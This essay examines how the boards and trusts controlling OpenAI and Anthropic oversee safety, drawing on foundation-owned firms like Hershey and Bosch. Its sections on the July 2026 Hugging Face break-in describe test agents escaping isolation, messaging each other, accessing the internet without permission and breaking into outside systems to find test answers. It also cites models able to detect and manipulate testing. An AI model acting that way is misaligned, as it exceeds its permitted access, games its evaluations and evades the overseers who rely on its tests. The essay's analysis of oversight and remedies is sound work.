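The time for safety testing is shorter still. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That is plausible for dangers the company already knows how to test for, but less so for new ones.

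At OpenAI, the chief executive's decision to release a model stands unless the Safety and Security Committee intervenes. OpenAI promised in September 2024 that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, but it set no minimum notice period. A briefing two days before a launch would satisfy the promise, though it would hardly give directors time to commission their own test.

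Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy let the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to go ahead with a model. If the model raised serious concerns, they had to send their reasons and the evidence to the board and the trustees before going ahead. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The trustees also have a separate right to advance notice of certain key actions by the board, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). It is unclear whether this right would apply if the chief executive approved a release without a board vote.

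Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's Trust has a public timetable of meetings. A body that met once a quarter would miss some releases unless someone called a special meeting. Anthropic designed the Trust to matter at "key junctures", when its decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. Occasional meetings would be enough if such junctures were rare, but each new frontier model may now be one.

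A model release can also come at an awkward time for a trustee or director who has doubts about it. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and the start of the company's presentations to investors the next day. There is no evidence that a trustee or director wanted to delay the models, but anyone who did would have had to say so just before the largest share sale in history.

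A developer can hold back a powerful model, at least from most customers. Anthropic did this in 2026 with an earlier version of Mythos, limiting access because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported on 26 June, in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, that the American government had released it to some companies. A new OpenAI model had a limited release the same day.

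The trustees' role is harder to establish. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, writes that they advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks. They may well have advised caution over Mythos. But the case is weak evidence for the Trust because, given the government's role, Anthropic might have limited the release whatever its trustees thought.

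### What OpenAI's safety committee knew in July 2026

The break-in of July 2026 is the best-documented test of whether a controlling body can respond in time. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models were supposed to stay cut off from the internet. They got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence:

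- **Late May:** An OpenAI team notices AI agents leaving messages where other agents can read them, and reaching the internet without permission.
- **5 July:** The security team responds to an outage that the agents have caused. It fixes some weaknesses, and testing resumes.
- **11 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and extend their access the next day.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an intrusion.
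- **19 July:** An alert at OpenAI leads its staff to the agents' activity. They connect it to Hugging Face a day later.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public that its models were responsible.

The people leading the security response on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some of them in May. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. If the response leaders did not understand the problem, the Safety and Security Committee is unlikely to have known about it.

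OpenAI involved the committee after identifying the cause. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on its new security controls and their effects. Three days later, Fortune (2026) published a statement in which OpenAI added that the committee was overseeing the review, by which time the agents had been active for weeks.

OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of its newest models. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI acknowledges that these steps delayed its research, but it describes them as the company's own decisions and does not say the committee ordered any of them.

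The committee's power to halt releases would not have prevented the break-in, because most of the damage came from testing a model that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee's power over safety procedures might have helped if its members had known that the existing procedures left such tests poorly monitored.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. By their account, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to keep releases on time, and added no security measures. Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, thinks the board should replace OpenAI's management but doubts that it will.

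How much expertise the company kept is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that OpenAI says the team remains. Even if the same people still do much the same work, it matters to a committee that relies on their findings whether they still have a leader who can bring it bad news.

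OpenAI's agreement with California requires the Foundation to give the committee enough staff and resources. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard that campaigners published in October 2026, cites another coalition's doubts that a handful of part-time directors can do the job. It reports that California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident. The investigation may show what the committee knew, which is unclear from OpenAI's account.

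Paul Christiano, who has relevant expertise, joined the Foundation's board on 9 September, seven weeks after OpenAI announced its part in the break-in. The California agreement had already required the Foundation to add a director from outside the company's board by late October, so the incident may have affected whom it appointed or when, more than whether it appointed someone.

### What Anthropic's trustees knew

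Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. It is unclear when the trustees learned of these incidents or what they advised. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies in October.

The Trust was short of members at the time. One trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. By October, according to Kahn, only three of the five seats were filled, until Christopher Stubbs took a fourth on the 21st. Ben Bernanke had joined only three weeks before the first disclosure. The three trustees, none of them a specialist in AI, had to oversee a company whose models had just behaved unexpectedly.

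Cuéllar's move also raises a question about independence, because his new job presumably came with pay from the company he was supposed to check as a trustee. There is no sign that the prospect of the job influenced his decisions, but a waiting period before trustees could take jobs at Anthropic would remove the doubt.

The trustees can address the public in the closing commentary of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026), which the company plans to publish every year. They can use it to say whether they think the company responded well to an incident, but a yearly commentary comes too late to affect the response.

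### Was the problem time or information?

Before the break-in, the missing information mattered more than how often OpenAI's committee met. Even if the committee had met every morning in June 2026, it would, as far as anyone can tell, have had no report of the agents' behaviour to discuss. If the team that noticed the agents in late May had told the committee at once, even a monthly schedule would have included a meeting before the break-in.

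Time mattered more once the agents reached Hugging Face, because they gained wide access to its systems within about two days. A committee would have struggled to gather its members, hear from engineers and agree on an order before much of the damage was done. Only people already on duty, or an automatic system, could have stopped the agents in time.

Information also has to reach someone who understands it. An agent that leaves a note for another agent may look like a curiosity or a minor bug. OpenAI's security leaders missed the importance of this behavior, and a director with a background in finance would have been very unlikely to recognize it. Hershey did not have this problem, because people in the town understood what selling the company meant.

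In 2023, OpenAI's directors did not trust what Altman told them, and meeting with him more often would not have solved that problem.

### Which remedies would help?

Standing authority to halt dangerous work would let someone act without waiting for a meeting. OpenAI's committee has this authority over releases, but the authority would be more useful if it clearly covered training, testing and models the company uses only internally. The committee could delegate it to a senior engineer who is always reachable.

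The objection is that a halt can cost a great deal and the person ordering it may be wrong. A time limit would reduce that risk. The judge in the Hershey case blocked the sale one day after the hearing and lifted the order six weeks later, when the trustees had dropped their plan. A safety officer's halt might also be temporary, expiring after three days unless the committee renewed it. This would give the committee time to learn the facts while keeping the losses from a mistaken halt fairly low.

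Deciding in advance what will cause a halt saves time in a crisis. OpenAI adopted a trigger of this kind after the break-in. When an alert of the most severe kind goes off, the staff on duty have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

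That estimate is encouraging but probably a little generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this very incident, and the company admits that future incidents may look different. A trigger protects the mission only as long as nobody weakens it to meet a deadline. The controlling body should therefore have to approve any change to a trigger, and receive the most severe alerts at the same time as the engineers. OpenAI says in its published plan that staff need clearer rules on who can approve a restart, but the plan does not give that decision to the committee.

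**Independent staff** would do most to solve the information problem. A few engineers working for the committee, with access to the company's test records, could have received the employees' warnings directly and asked why the tests lacked monitoring. Outside evaluators can do some of this work, but OpenAI brought in two such groups, METR and Redwood Research, only after the break-in.

The committee would be safer with some investigators whom OpenAI could not dismiss. OpenAI might reasonably object that giving more people access to its secrets means more leaks, and that a second safety team could blur responsibility, but people who depend on the company for their jobs are in a weaker position to challenge it. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had been involved in the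 investigation. The case for independent investigators does not depend on why those researchers were dismissed.

Anthropic's trustees need such staff at least as much. Bernanke and Stubbs are used to judging complicated evidence, which would help them question an expert's report but not notice that a report was missing.

A board needs a rehearsed succession plan in case the chief executive is part of the problem. Novo Nordisk had no permanent successor when it announced its chief executive's departure in May 2025. He could stay for the twelve weeks until the new one took over in August because the company's factories and sales continued much as before. OpenAI went through two interim chief executives in less than a week in 2023. An AI developer's board should therefore agree on an emergency replacement every year and confirm that the person would accept.

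A named successor could become a rival to the chief executive, so the board might want to keep the name private. Having a successor ready would not help with a technical failure like the one in July 2026, but it would make it easier for the board to remove a chief executive who had hidden such a failure.

The controlling body should also plan for its own vacancies. Anthropic's Trust had vacancies among its members in autumn 2026, and had earlier left one of its seats on the company's board empty for months. A list of candidates who had already agreed to serve would have shortened both gaps.

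## Does it matter that the harm could fall on everyone?

It matters because a company's owners bear only part of the loss from a very large disaster. A bad decision by Hershey's trustees mostly hurts the school, the other shareholders and the town, but if an AI developer releases a model that helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will have no connection to the company. Foundation ownership has not reliably prevented harm to outsiders, and the older companies had regulators to stop some of their most dangerous products.

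### When the owners gain and the public loses

A company can lose no more than it owns. Limited liability means that its shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but do not have to cover its unpaid debts. Once a disaster is big enough to ruin the company, its owners lose nothing more if the damage is ten times worse.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is about to release a model, and a foundation owns a quarter of its shares. If all goes well, the release adds $10 billion to the company's value and gives customers $5 billion of benefit beyond what they pay. But there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses the model to cause a disaster that costs the public $30 trillion. If that happens, the victims receive the company's entire $1 trillion and bear the remaining $29 trillion themselves.

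| | If all goes well | If disaster strikes | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | +$10 billion | −$1 trillion | +$9 billion |
| Foundation's quarter of the company | +$2.5 billion | −$250 billion | +$2.2 billion |
| Customers and the public | +$5 billion | −$29 trillion | −$24 billion |
| Society as a whole | +$15 billion | −$30 trillion | −$15 billion |

A board that considered only the company's value would approve the release, and so would a foundation that wanted money for its grants, even though society would be better off without the release.

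The numbers are invented, but a loss of that size is possible. The economists David Cutler and Larry Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans for the possibility that AI could help a well-funded team make weapons at least as destructive as Covid-19.

The example also shows how far the company's limit on acceptable risk can exceed society's. Let *p* be the chance of disaster, *G* the company's gain, *W* the company's total value, *C* the customers' gain and *H* the harm. The release benefits the company if *p* < *G* / (*G* + *W*), which is about 1 in 100 here. It benefits society only if *p* < (*G* + *C*) / (*G* + *C* + *H*), or about 1 in 2,000. If the risk is between those two figures, the release benefits the owners but harms society overall.

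Nobody can measure such risks precisely enough to settle the question. In explaining its new safety policy in February, Anthropic (2026) said its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. If experts can't tell a risk of 1 in 200 from one of 1 in 20,000, a board may believe whichever figure suits its incentives.

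A foundation with nearly all its wealth in one company may be more cautious than other shareholders, because it could no longer make grants if the company were ruined. But this caution mainly protects the company. In the example, the foundation would lose the same $250 billion whether the disaster cost the public $1 trillion or $30 trillion.

Lawsuits can make a company pay for some of the harm it does to outsiders. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) argues that existing law can deal with most harm from AI, because courts can usually trace it to a company's failure in design, testing or supervision. The two gaps it identifies are harm that nobody taking reasonable care could have foreseen, and offences that require intent or knowledge when no person had it. Closing those gaps would still not compensate victims for losses beyond what the company can pay.

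### Have foundations restrained their companies before?

Bosch's part in the diesel-emissions scandal shows that foundation ownership does not guarantee responsible conduct. From 2008 Bosch supplied carmakers with about 17 million engine-control devices, some of which ran illegal software. Cars with that software emitted more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed, which could harm anyone breathing near a busy road.

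German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million in 2019 for negligent quality control, according to DW's *Bosch pays 90-million-euro fine over diesel scandal* (2019). The prosecutors believed that employees of the carmakers had taken the initiative. *Germany fines Bosch over 'dieselgate' role* (2019) reports that €88 million of the fine was for the estimated profit Bosch had made and only €2 million was a penalty. The total was roughly a thousandth of Bosch's annual sales.

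In the California Attorney General's *Stipulation for Entry of Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, filed in November 2022, the state made a more serious accusation, that Bosch had knowingly developed or refined software that Volkswagen and Fiat Chrysler used to evade emissions rules. Bosch settled without admitting this and accepted a permanent ban on knowingly supplying such software. It had already introduced new rules for checking its software and recording the checks.

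There is no public evidence that the trust controlling Bosch knew about the software. Its members could hardly have inspected engine code themselves, so they depended on managers to tell them about problems, much as OpenAI's safety committee does. Foundation ownership was not an obvious cause of the scandal either. Volkswagen, where the founding family and a German state hold most of the votes, fitted illegal software to 11 million cars and paid far more for it. Still, Bosch had patient owners and gave its dividends to charity, and neither stopped its engineers from helping customers break the law.

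In a smaller case, Novo Nordisk agreed in 2017 to pay about $59 million to settle US Department of Justice claims over Victoza, a diabetes drug. The company was required to warn doctors of a possible cancer risk, and the department alleged that some sales representatives had played the warning down. The settlement did not establish that Novo Nordisk was liable.

Two cases are weak evidence about foundation-owned companies in general, and broader research is more favourable. In *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), Schröder and Thomsen applied the matching method from their study of profits to data from 2003 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies had better environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, by 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points according to IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*. Copenhagen Business School lists emission cuts, human rights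 and product responsibility among their strengths, and adds that they kept up this work during the 2008 financial crisis, when other companies reduced theirs.

However, the advantage may depend on the comparison. In Schroeder and Thomsen's earlier draft of the study, foundation-owned companies did better than family firms but merely no worse than investor-owned ones. ESG ratings are also a poor guide to hidden misconduct. In September 2015 the Dow Jones Sustainability Index named Volkswagen the world's most sustainable carmaker, days before American regulators accused it of cheating on emissions tests.

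The research gives some reason to expect a foundation-owned company to treat outsiders a little better in its ordinary business. It does not show how such a company would behave if a profitable product had a small chance of causing a catastrophe, because ratings of emissions and working conditions do not measure that.

### Who can block a dangerous product?

Novo Nordisk cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence and approved it. Carmakers that buy Bosch's parts need an emissions certificate before they can sell a new model there. Novo Nordisk's foundation and Bosch's trust have therefore never had to be the public's last protection against a dangerous product, and regulators may deserve part of the credit for their good reputation.

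As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires a regulator to approve a frontier AI model before its release. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model. The American government had a part in the limited release of Anthropic's Mythos in June, but not through a routine licensing system like the one for medicines.

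For most releases, the decision therefore rests with the company. If its safety committee fails to stop a dangerous model, it cannot count on a public agency to do so. So the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust have a harder job than the foundations they are often compared with, and they also have less experience.

Official approval has limits too. The illegal diesel software recognised official tests and reduced emissions only during them, so the cars passed. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Anthropic warns in its safety policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". An AI regulator would therefore need to monitor how models behave in use, as well as test them before release.

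### Would restraint only pass the work to others?

If the foundation in the example stops the release, a competitor may sell a similar model to the same customers. Fried and Reiter expect this as long as only one or two developers have mission boards, because the others will rush to take up any profitable work those boards abandon.

Suppose a competitor is 90% likely to release an equally risky model if the first developer holds back. The expected benefit to society of holding back falls from $15 billion to $1.5 billion, while the developer still gives up $9 billion. If the competitor is careless and its model has a 1 in 500 chance of causing the disaster, its release would cost society about $45 billion in expectation, and the public would have been safer with the first developer's model.

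Anthropic used a similar argument to change its safety policy on 24 February 2026. Since 2023 the policy had required Anthropic to introduce stricter protections if a model became able to do something especially dangerous, and to pause development if it could not introduce them in time.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

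Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has not matched. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is accelerating dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Outside those two situations, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. The promise therefore does not cover a close race with a careless competitor, which may be the most dangerous situation.

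Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they doubt it would have paused under the old policy, which already let it lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic might not keep.

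But the rivalry argument works best if a careful developer's model keeps a careless developer's model off the market. If both companies release their models, the public faces both risks, and withholding either model would remove one of them. The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, concludes that leading AI companies favour money over mission when the two conflict, whatever their legal structure.

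Anthropic's trustees could not have vetoed the change. Under the policy, the board approves revisions after consulting the Trust, and the February revision came seven weeks before directors chosen by the Trust first formed a majority. The trustees' advice is not public.

The trustees have since gained some influence over how Anthropic applies the policy. In April the company gave them the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund add that the February version requires Anthropic to get the trustees' approval of a risk report if it goes ahead partly on the grounds that its model adds little to the existing danger. This check is useful because a company under commercial pressure could easily understate the danger its own model adds.

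### Can one developer's restraint lead to common rules?

A leading developer's restraint can allow more time for safety work and persuade others to follow. OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September 2026 after its agents behaved unexpectedly on government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the second such halt in three months. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

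OpenAI later said that the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost". But it still raised about $11 billion in November, so the pauses had not driven investors away. A leading developer can evidently withstand a short pause, although this does not show that it could withstand one lasting a year.

Anthropic's original safety policy is a good example of voluntary restraint spreading. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. The policies also helped shape laws in California, New York and Europe, but those laws mainly took up the duty to publish a plan, which is a much lighter burden than a pause. Williams and Freund fear that competitors could now cite Anthropic's February change to justify weakening their own promises.

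Shared limits would deal with the rivalry problem more directly, because a developer that stopped at an agreed point would not fall behind others that also stopped there. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

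OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower scores are better, so a limit would be a score that developers agreed not to go below. OpenAI published its own scores, though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that this would help competitors see where it stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

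Anthropic responded within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its equivalent figures and offering to collaborate on shared measures. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warned that perplexity is an incomplete basis for a limit. It measures a model after its first stage of training, on large amounts of text, so it does not capture the later stage, in which reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and write code.

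Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much this matters from models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose 52% as fast as they did among the leading models. If the same holds for the most advanced models, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially if developers under a cap put all their effort into other kinds of training.

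The proposal also lacks the parts needed to enforce it. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Each developer would benefit from secretly carrying on while the others stopped, so an agreement without inspections might not last. A controlling body could hold its own company to the limit but would have no power over competitors.

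A government could enforce a limit on all frontier AI developers, but the American government seems unlikely to do so soon. In September, President Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### What if the government opposes the company's limits?

Governments take an interest in technology this powerful, and they may want a developer to be less cautious. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use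 of it in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August 2026. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to treat the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk.

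On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed several similar rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

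The Pentagon's contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue, so Anthropic could afford to lose it. The dispute is more worrying as a precedent. Special shares that protect a controlling body from investors cannot protect the company from a government that is both a customer and a lawmaker. It is also unclear what part Anthropic's trustees played in the decision to insist on the two limits.

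Government intervention can protect a mission. State attorneys general kept OpenAI's charity in control, and Pennsylvania's stopped the sale of Hershey. People also disagree about whether a private company should be able to limit how an elected government uses a technology for national defence, a question Hershey's trustees have never had to answer.

### Should a company carry this responsibility at all?

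Roberto Tallarita concludes that company governance cannot replace public control of catastrophic risks in the long term. Board Agenda reported in December 2023 his view that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". He thinks good governance can help during a transition but wants governments to take over controlling these risks. Fried and Reiter also advise regulators not to rely on mission boards, partly because they expect few companies to adopt them voluntarily.

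The same danger can be a reason to want a mission body. Fried and Reiter accept that governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-changing technology, so people inside the companies might do some good. In the numerical example, the shareholders have no financial reason to stop the release, and no regulator has to approve it. Only a controlling body with a duty to count the public's losses has both a reason and the power to stop it.

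These views are compatible if a mission body is a temporary protection. It can stop its own company from making a reckless release, which is useful while the law requires no outside approval. But it becomes harmful if politicians treat it as a reason to delay regulation, because it has no authority over other developers.

Anthropic says the best solution is probably for outside bodies to judge whether each leading developer has made a convincing case for safety. Williams and Freund argue that, by this logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Its trustees could press it to do so. Unlike a pause, a law that applied to every developer would not send Anthropic's customers to a less careful competitor.

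## Which lessons from foundation-owned companies still apply?

The older companies offer four useful lessons about how to run a foundation's board, though they cannot show that a foundation will keep AI safe. The lessons are to keep most of the foundation's directors off the company's board, limit terms and conflicts of interest, report to the public, and let an outsider enforce the mission. OpenAI falls short mainly on separate boards and conflicts of interest, while Anthropic lacks a public enforcer.

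### Problems that any self-appointed board can have

A board that chooses its own members has similar weaknesses whatever its company makes. Members may stay for decades or have business interests that conflict with their duties. They usually depend on the company's managers for information, and few outsiders can check their work. The Hershey Trust's disputes over pay and conflicts of interest were not specific to the chocolate business. A rule that stops trustees from voting on contracts with their own businesses works equally well at a chocolate company and an AI developer.

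Foundation-owned companies are most useful as a guide to disclosure and conflicts of interest. The pressures particular to AI developers make them harder for a foundation to restrain, but those pressures don't justify letting the foundation's directors work in secret or approve contracts with companies they partly own.

Foundation ownership can go badly wrong under poor rules, as it did with Denmark's savings banks. From 1988 Danish law let savings associations become listed banks controlled by foundations, and required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, report that only six of the 17 associations that converted survived to 2009. Some failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks, which was partly blamed on poor monitoring by the foundations' directors.

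In 2011 Denmark reversed the rule. Directors who also sat on the bank's board could no longer form a majority of a banking foundation's board, and the two boards could not have the same chair. Overlap may not have been the only problem, since these banks also lacked an admired founder whose work the directors wanted to continue.

### Separate boards

Hansmann and Thomsen tested whether companies do better when their foundations keep some distance from them. They studied 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008, in each of which a foundation held more than half of the votes. They gave a point for each of these features:

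- no more than two of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board
- the company has outside shareholders but no stock market listing
- the company has a stock market listing
- the foundation owns more than one company
- the foundation and the company have different addresses
- the foundation's charter includes a general charitable purpose

A company cannot be both listed and unlisted, so the highest possible score is five. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets 1.1 percentage points higher, after adjusting for company size, age, industry and year. That is a large difference, since the average return was only 5%, but the estimate is imprecise, and anything from about 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points would fit the data. An earlier version of the study, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013), covered 113 companies and reached the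 same conclusion.

The results for shared directors alone are less simple.

| Share of the foundation's board with a role at the company | Share of observations | Average return on assets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7% | 3.5% |
| Up to 25% | 16% | 9.4% |
| 25% to 50% | 17% | 4.5% |
| 50% to 75% | 18% | 3.9% |
| 75% to just under 100% | 3% | 4.5% |
| All | 39% | 4.0% |

Foundation-owned companies did best when they shared one or two directors with the foundation. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that such a foundation is independent enough to be critical but still knows what is happening in the company. But the groups are small, and the one with no shared directors amounts to about eight companies, so its poor result could easily be chance. After adjustment for other differences, companies with no more than two shared directors had returns about 1.4 points higher, but the evidence for that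 figure is weak.

The study also cannot prove that distance causes higher profits, because a profitable company can more easily list its shares or pay for separate offices. When Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company only with itself over time, the effect vanished, but foundations rarely changed their arrangements within five years, so the test had few changes to measure. Companies' scores in 1998 predicted their profits a decade later, while their profits in 1998 did not predict high scores later, which is better evidence that distance raises profits.

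The OpenAI Foundation shares nine of its 11 directors with the company. A majority overlap was common in Denmark at the time of the study, when 60% of the companies studied shared most of their foundation's directors. Danish foundations must now avoid a majority overlap or explain why they have one. The overlap is much smaller at Novo Nordisk, and there is none at Anthropic.

OpenAI regards its close ties to the Foundation as an advantage, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Its public defence of those ties is mostly Bret Taylor's argument that the Foundation's wealth grows with the company, which explains why the Foundation should own shares but not why the same people should run both organisations.

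A better argument for sharing directors is that they know the business. A foundation whose directors never attend company meetings may hear about a dangerous model too late, and the low profits of the Danish companies that share no directors with their foundations give this argument some support. But sharing directors helps only if someone tells the company's board about the danger, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI's shared directors knew about its agents' strange behaviour before the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026.

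One or two shared directors, or an observer like Paul Christiano, could keep the Foundation informed. If seven of the nine shared directors gave up their Foundation seats to outsiders, the overlap would fall to 18%, within the range where Danish companies did best. Investors could not block the change, because they have no vote on the Foundation's board.

California has its own precedent for separate boards. When nonprofit health insurers there became for-profit companies in the 1990s, their charitable assets went to new foundations, such as the California Endowment, that had no governing ties to the companies. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the Chronicle that OpenAI and its Foundation, by contrast, are tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". But the health foundations had an easier job, because they only had to spend the money, not oversee the insurers.

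### Does distance help a board judge safety?

Hansmann and Thomsen measured profits, so their results do not show that separate boards make better decisions about safety. Their score also includes a point for having outside shareholders. Those shareholders may keep a Danish foundation alert to poor performance, but at an AI developer they are a source of the pressure that the foundation is supposed to resist. OpenAI should therefore appoint different directors to its foundation and its company, but should not aim for a high overall score.

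Hansmann and Thomsen offer two explanations for their results but cannot tell from their data which is right. The first is that managers find it harder to win over directors who don't help run the company. This should apply to safety as well as profit, because directors who have spent months planning a product launch will struggle to judge its dangers objectively.

The second explanation is that a separate board comes to see itself as the founder's heir, with a duty to keep the company successful. That sense of duty may be less helpful at an AI developer, where directors might be proud of the company's growth and reluctant to slow it. It would help only if they identified more with the mission than with the business.

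Danish foundations with higher scores also seem more willing to replace managers. About 6.5% of the companies changed their chief executive each year, and each extra point multiplied the odds of a change by 1.6. The link was probably stronger where profits were low, which suggests these boards were responding to poor results. An AI developer's board may need to be as willing to replace managers, but it must also consider whether the staff will leave.

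A board that keeps its distance from the company will find it harder to stay well informed about safety than about financial performance. A foundation can see from a falling share price that something is wrong, without relying on the managers, but there is no such signal for a model that is becoming dangerous. A separate board at an AI developer therefore needs its own evaluators, although they could lose their independence too. In the Danish study, companies whose foundation had a full-time chief executive were less profitable, and Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that such an executive may come to identify with the company.

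On balance, separate boards are worth having at an AI developer. The main argument for them is that people are bad at supervising themselves, and it applies to safety as much as to profits.

### Term limits and conflicts of interest

Hershey is the clearest precedent for term limits, since the trust's 2016 settlement limited future terms to ten years. There is little evidence that such limits improve a board. Hansmann and Thomsen found that directors of Danish foundations had served an average of 9.8 years, compared with 6.8 at listed companies without a foundation owner. Foundation-owned companies performed about as well as others, so the longer service did no obvious harm.

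Knowledge goes out of date faster in AI than in chocolate making, which strengthens the case for regular turnover. But neither AI developer has a problem with long service yet. Anthropic set up its Trust only in 2023 and has had more trouble filling seats than replacing long-serving trustees.

Anthropic's trustees serve renewable one-year terms, which makes it easy to replace a poor trustee but also lets the majority drop a colleague who disagrees with them. A single term of about six years would protect dissent better and still bring in new people. The controlling body should adopt any term limit itself, before a dispute begins. At Ben & Jerry's, the parent company introduced a nine-year limit while the two sides were in court, which disqualified the independent board's chair.

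Conflicts of interest are a more urgent problem. Danish foundations pay their directors modest fixed fees, an average of $13,593 a year in Hansmann and Thomsen's data, and give them no shares or share options in the company. The foundations must also disclose in their audited accounts any transactions that involve a conflict of interest. Very few cases of directors profiting from such deals have come to light, perhaps partly because of this rule, though others may have gone undetected.

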